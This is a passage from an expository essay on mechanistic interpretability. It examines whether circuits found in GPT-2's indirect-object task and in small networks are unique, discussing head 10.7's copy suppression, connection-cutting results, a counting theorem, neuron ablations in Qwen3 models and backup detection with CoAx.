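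The effect of removing A is another reason to doubt that A and B are independent. If they were, the model should still be able to use B without A. Removing A leaves 1,193 of B's connections in place, but the remaining model picks the right name only 46% of the time, which is about chance. Either B needs some of the 96 connections it shares with A, or the other remaining connections interfere with B.

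### Three connections that do the task

Chen, Jin and colleagues tested every subset of the 11 shared connections and found three that choose the right name on 86.7% of prompts with everything else set to zero:

input → MLP 0 → value input of head 10.7 → output

Head 10.7 is a surprising member because it is one of the two negative name movers, which lower the score of the name they attend to. When Wang and colleagues reversed the sign of what these heads write, that name was among the top five tokens 98% of the time. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024), which classifies heads from their weights alone, also labels both heads as suppressing names.

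McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied head 10.7 on ordinary web text. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared, the head attends to that word and lowers its score. For example, it makes a second "love" less likely after "All's fair in love and". This behaviour accounts for 76.9% of the head's direct effect on the model's output. To see what the head does to a token it attends to, they computed

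change in logits = *W*_U · *W*_OV · MLP₀(token's vector)

where *W*_OV combines the head's value and output matrices and *W*_U turns the result into logits. This is the same route as the three-connection circuit. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, the attended token was among the ten whose scores fell most.

A circuit that only suppresses names can still favour the right one. The three-connection circuit leaves out every connection into the head's query and key, so the test sets both inputs to zero at every position. All the attention scores are then equal, and the head attends evenly to the whole prompt. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which has 14 tokens, "Mary" gets 1/14 of the attention and the two occurrences of "John" together get 2/14. If the head suppresses both names about equally for a given amount of attention, it lowers "John" about twice as much as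 "Mary", which favours "Mary".

This explanation is inferred from the graph and the head's known behaviour. If it is correct, the circuit should choose whichever name occurs less often. Researchers could test it by adding mentions of "Mary" or by looking at the head's attention while the circuit runs.

In the full model, by contrast, the name movers predict "Mary", so head 10.7 attends to "Mary" and lowers its score. This is why path patching showed that the head's connection to the output normally works against the right answer. The three-connection circuit therefore appears to solve the task by a route that the whole model doesn't rely on. Setting the rest of the model to zero largely created this mechanism, by removing the information that normally directs the head's attention.

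The same trick may underlie many of the larger circuits. Removing the three connections from the circuits found with the overlap penalty reduced their average accuracy to 52.3%. When Chen, Jin and colleagues excluded the connections from the start, DiscoGP couldn't find any circuit with more than 80% accuracy on the mixed prompts. So the low-overlap circuits may be versions of one mechanism with different additions, though not the mechanism that GPT-2 normally uses.

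### Cutting the chain in the full model

Chen, Jin and colleagues also cut the three connections in the full model, leaving everything else intact.

| Connections cut | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Input → MLP 0 | 99.9% |
| MLP 0 → value of 10.7 | 99.9% |
| 10.7 → output | 99.8% |
| Any two | 31.3–31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

They conclude that none of the three connections is indispensable, even within the small circuit. The table supports this for the full model, which has thousands of other connections to use. But in the circuit by itself, every connection is indispensable, because the three form a single chain and cutting any one of them stops information about the prompt from reaching the output.

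The single-cut results are consistent with the full model not relying on this chain, but the double-cut results are puzzling. One cut already breaks the chain, so any extra damage from a second must come from other paths that use the same connections. For example, once 10.7 → output is cut, changing the head's value input can affect the answer only through MLP 10 and the components of layer 11. It isn't clear why this would make the model prefer the wrong name on more than two-thirds of prompts. The result for input → MLP 0 is also odd, since Wang and colleagues found that knocking out MLP 0 alone reverses the logit difference. If the double-cut figures are correct, the full model depends on some combination of these connections, even though it doesn't need the chain intact.

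The paper's other argument against an essential core uses the two name orders. DiscoGP could find accurate circuits without the three connections when it searched on ABBA prompts alone or on BABA prompts alone. Chen, Jin and colleagues take this to mean that the core looks essential only because IOI combines two tasks. But a circuit could succeed on one order by always choosing the name in the same position, so its success doesn't show that it can identify the indirect object.

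### The existence theorem

Chen, Jin and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to expect several circuits. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

- Each connection adds a separate term to the residual stream, with no layer normalisation.
- On the task's prompts, the effects of the connections on the logits add up, apart from a small error.
- The model's top answer leads the runner-up by at least γ on every prompt, and the circuit's logits differ from the model's by less than γ/2.

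The last assumption guarantees that the circuit gives the same answer as the model. Even if the top logit falls by almost γ/2 and the runner-up rises by almost γ/2, the top logit is still higher. By the theorem, if two sets of connections have little overlap but nearly the same total effect on the logits, both are accurate circuits.

The proof that some pairs of circuits have nearly the same effect but little overlap is a counting argument. It divides the possible outputs into small bins. If there are more circuits of a given size than bins, at least two circuits must fall into the same bin and so have nearly the same effect. If there are enough circuits per bin, some bin must contain two that also have little overlap.

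This counting argument makes multiple circuits plausible but doesn't show that GPT-2 has them. It shows that two circuits agree with each other, but their agreement with the model is an assumption. The counting condition is also hard to meet. The graph in the proof has one connection for each head and MLP layer, which gives 2¹⁵⁶ possible circuits in GPT-2 small. Matching just the logits of the two names on 100 prompts means matching 200 numbers, which gives at least 2²⁰⁰ bins, so the argument wouldn't guarantee even one matching pair. A finer graph has far more circuits, but adding the effects of separate connections is a doubtful approximation when a search removes about 97% of the connections.

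### Counting every circuit in a small network

In very small networks, researchers can count the circuits directly. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR (1 if exactly one input is 1). They ran every possible subnetwork by itself and found 85 that gave the right answer every time.

They also tried to describe each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. On average, about 536 different descriptions fitted each circuit, which gave more than 45,000 explanations of one network. No network had exactly one explanation, and the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, although the search covered only the sparser circuits.

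So passing the standard tests doesn't guarantee a unique explanation. But the count overstates the number of separate mechanisms, because it includes both a working circuit and any larger working circuit that contains it. XOR also has only four combinations of inputs, which makes it an easy test to pass. Training one network on several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, though the number levelled off after four functions. A language model has to do many tasks with the same parts, which may leave less room for alternative explanations, but it is also vastly larger, which may leave more.

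### Alternative sets of neurons

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, did an exhaustive count in pretrained models by limiting it to 12 neurons at a time. Yavuz started from a demonstration in Cammarata's essay on interpretable neurons, in which Qwen3-32B answers "Scar" to a riddle about *The Lion King*, but removing 18 neurons changes its answer to "Simba".

Yavuz used two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The model has to identify Simba first, then Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and set them to the values they take when the question is only "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" This made three small models prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, while using 12 random neurons never had this effect.

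Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. The smallest subset that changed the preferred answer had between one and eight neurons, depending on the case. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common each changed the answer on its own. Such pairs were much more common when the right answer led by less than 4 logits (13 of 15 cases) than when it led by more (4 of 13), though Yavuz chose this cut-off after seeing some of the results.

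When the model's top answer scores only slightly above the next one, a small change is enough to reverse their order, and many different sets of neurons can cause that change. The alternative sets therefore depend partly on how close the model was to changing its answer. These sets can disrupt an answer, but a set that can do so is not necessarily a circuit that can produce it.

Whether a group of neurons counts as part of a circuit can also depend on the ablation method. In one experiment, Qwen3-0.6B had to choose the capital of a country from two options. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero (zero ablation) reduced the right answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But giving the selected neurons their values from other capital questions (resample ablation) also had almost no effect, because those values were nearly the same on every question. The model needs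 some constant signal from these neurons, but there is no sign that they carry information about a particular capital. Zero ablation would therefore include them in the circuit, while resample ablation would leave them out. The two methods don't always disagree. For neurons chosen by zero ablation on the two-step questions in Qwen3-1.7B, values from another question did about as much damage as zeros.

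### Backups, parallel routes and weak tests

When two different circuits both pass, one of them may be a backup that acts only after damage. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, prove that scores measured in the undamaged model can fail to tell a completely dormant backup from an irrelevant component. Both have no effect when removed. Their method, CoAx, therefore removes a known set of components S and looks for others whose importance grows:

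score of *u* = size of the effect of removing *u* after S − size of the effect of removing *u* alone

On IOI they used the three name movers as S. Removing those heads lowered the logit difference by only 0.28, from 2.57. CoAx ranked the eight known backup name movers well above most other heads, with an area under the curve of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best score from the undamaged model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the area under the curve fell to 0.40, so the method finds backups for particular heads rather than just heads that matter in any damaged model. It requires the researcher to know S in advance.

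A growing effect doesn't prove that a component was dormant, because two parallel routes joined by an OR gate give the same result even though both are active from the start. The two cases differ in whether the component's output changes. Gong and colleagues took the heads that CoAx had selected, froze them at their normal outputs, and then removed the name movers. The logit difference fell sharply, which shows that these heads normally compensate for the removal by changing their outputs.

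A model can recover after damage partly because it suppresses the answer less, which makes it look as if it has a spare mechanism for finding the answer. McDougall and colleagues found that the two negative name movers account for 39% of the recovery after the name movers are removed. With nothing predicting "Mary", these heads have less to suppress.

Models can also use parallel routes when running normally. In the IOI circuit, duplicate token heads and induction heads both signal that "John" has occurred before, and both are active on ordinary prompts. A circuit that kept only one of these groups might still pass a faithfulness test. Chen, Jin and colleagues believe that their low-overlap circuits are alternatives of this kind, already active whenever the model does the task. But they tested those circuits with about 97% of the connections set to zero. Under that much damage, a backup could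 also be active, as could a combination of parts that never works together in the normal model.

The last possibility, that the test is too weak to exclude such combinations, fits the IOI results best. The test only checks which of two names has the higher score, and the three-connection circuit seems to pass it by counting names. Conmy and colleagues had already found that when removed parts were replaced with zeros, some searches could produce high-scoring subgraphs even in networks with reset weights. A training procedure that can choose among 32,491 connections may simply be building a working circuit out of them. The low-overlap pairs are therefore only weak evidence that GPT-2 has many mechanisms for IOI, though they are good evidence that passing the test doesn't identify a unique circuit.

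### Why circuits may still be informative

Few of the critics recommend giving up on circuits. Chen, Jin and colleagues regard the circuits they found as meaningful and causally relevant, but as examples from a large family. Makou and colleagues agree that searches sample from a family of circuits, but their transfer tests suggest that its members can share one mechanism. They recommend repeating the search and keeping the connections that appear in most runs. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard also think circuits may have a stable core even though some connections vary. An overlap score would miss this core because it counts every connection equally. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average overlap across at least 100 resampled data sets is above 0.8.

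Another reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique to be useful. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* compares circuits to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. If the aim is to predict or control a model, two circuits that do this equally well may both be acceptable. The comparison holds only if the circuits also agree on new cases. The three-connection circuit matches GPT-2 on most IOI prompts, but if it works by counting names, its output should differ from GPT-2's on prompts that mention "Mary" more often than "John".

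McDougall and colleagues' work on head 10.7 supports a different defence, which is that findings about a component can hold even if any one circuit is in doubt. They established what the head does from its weights and its behaviour across ordinary text, without assuming that a task has only one circuit. Their account also explains why the head appears to oppose the right answer on IOI, and how it could produce the right answer once a test has cut off its queries and keys.
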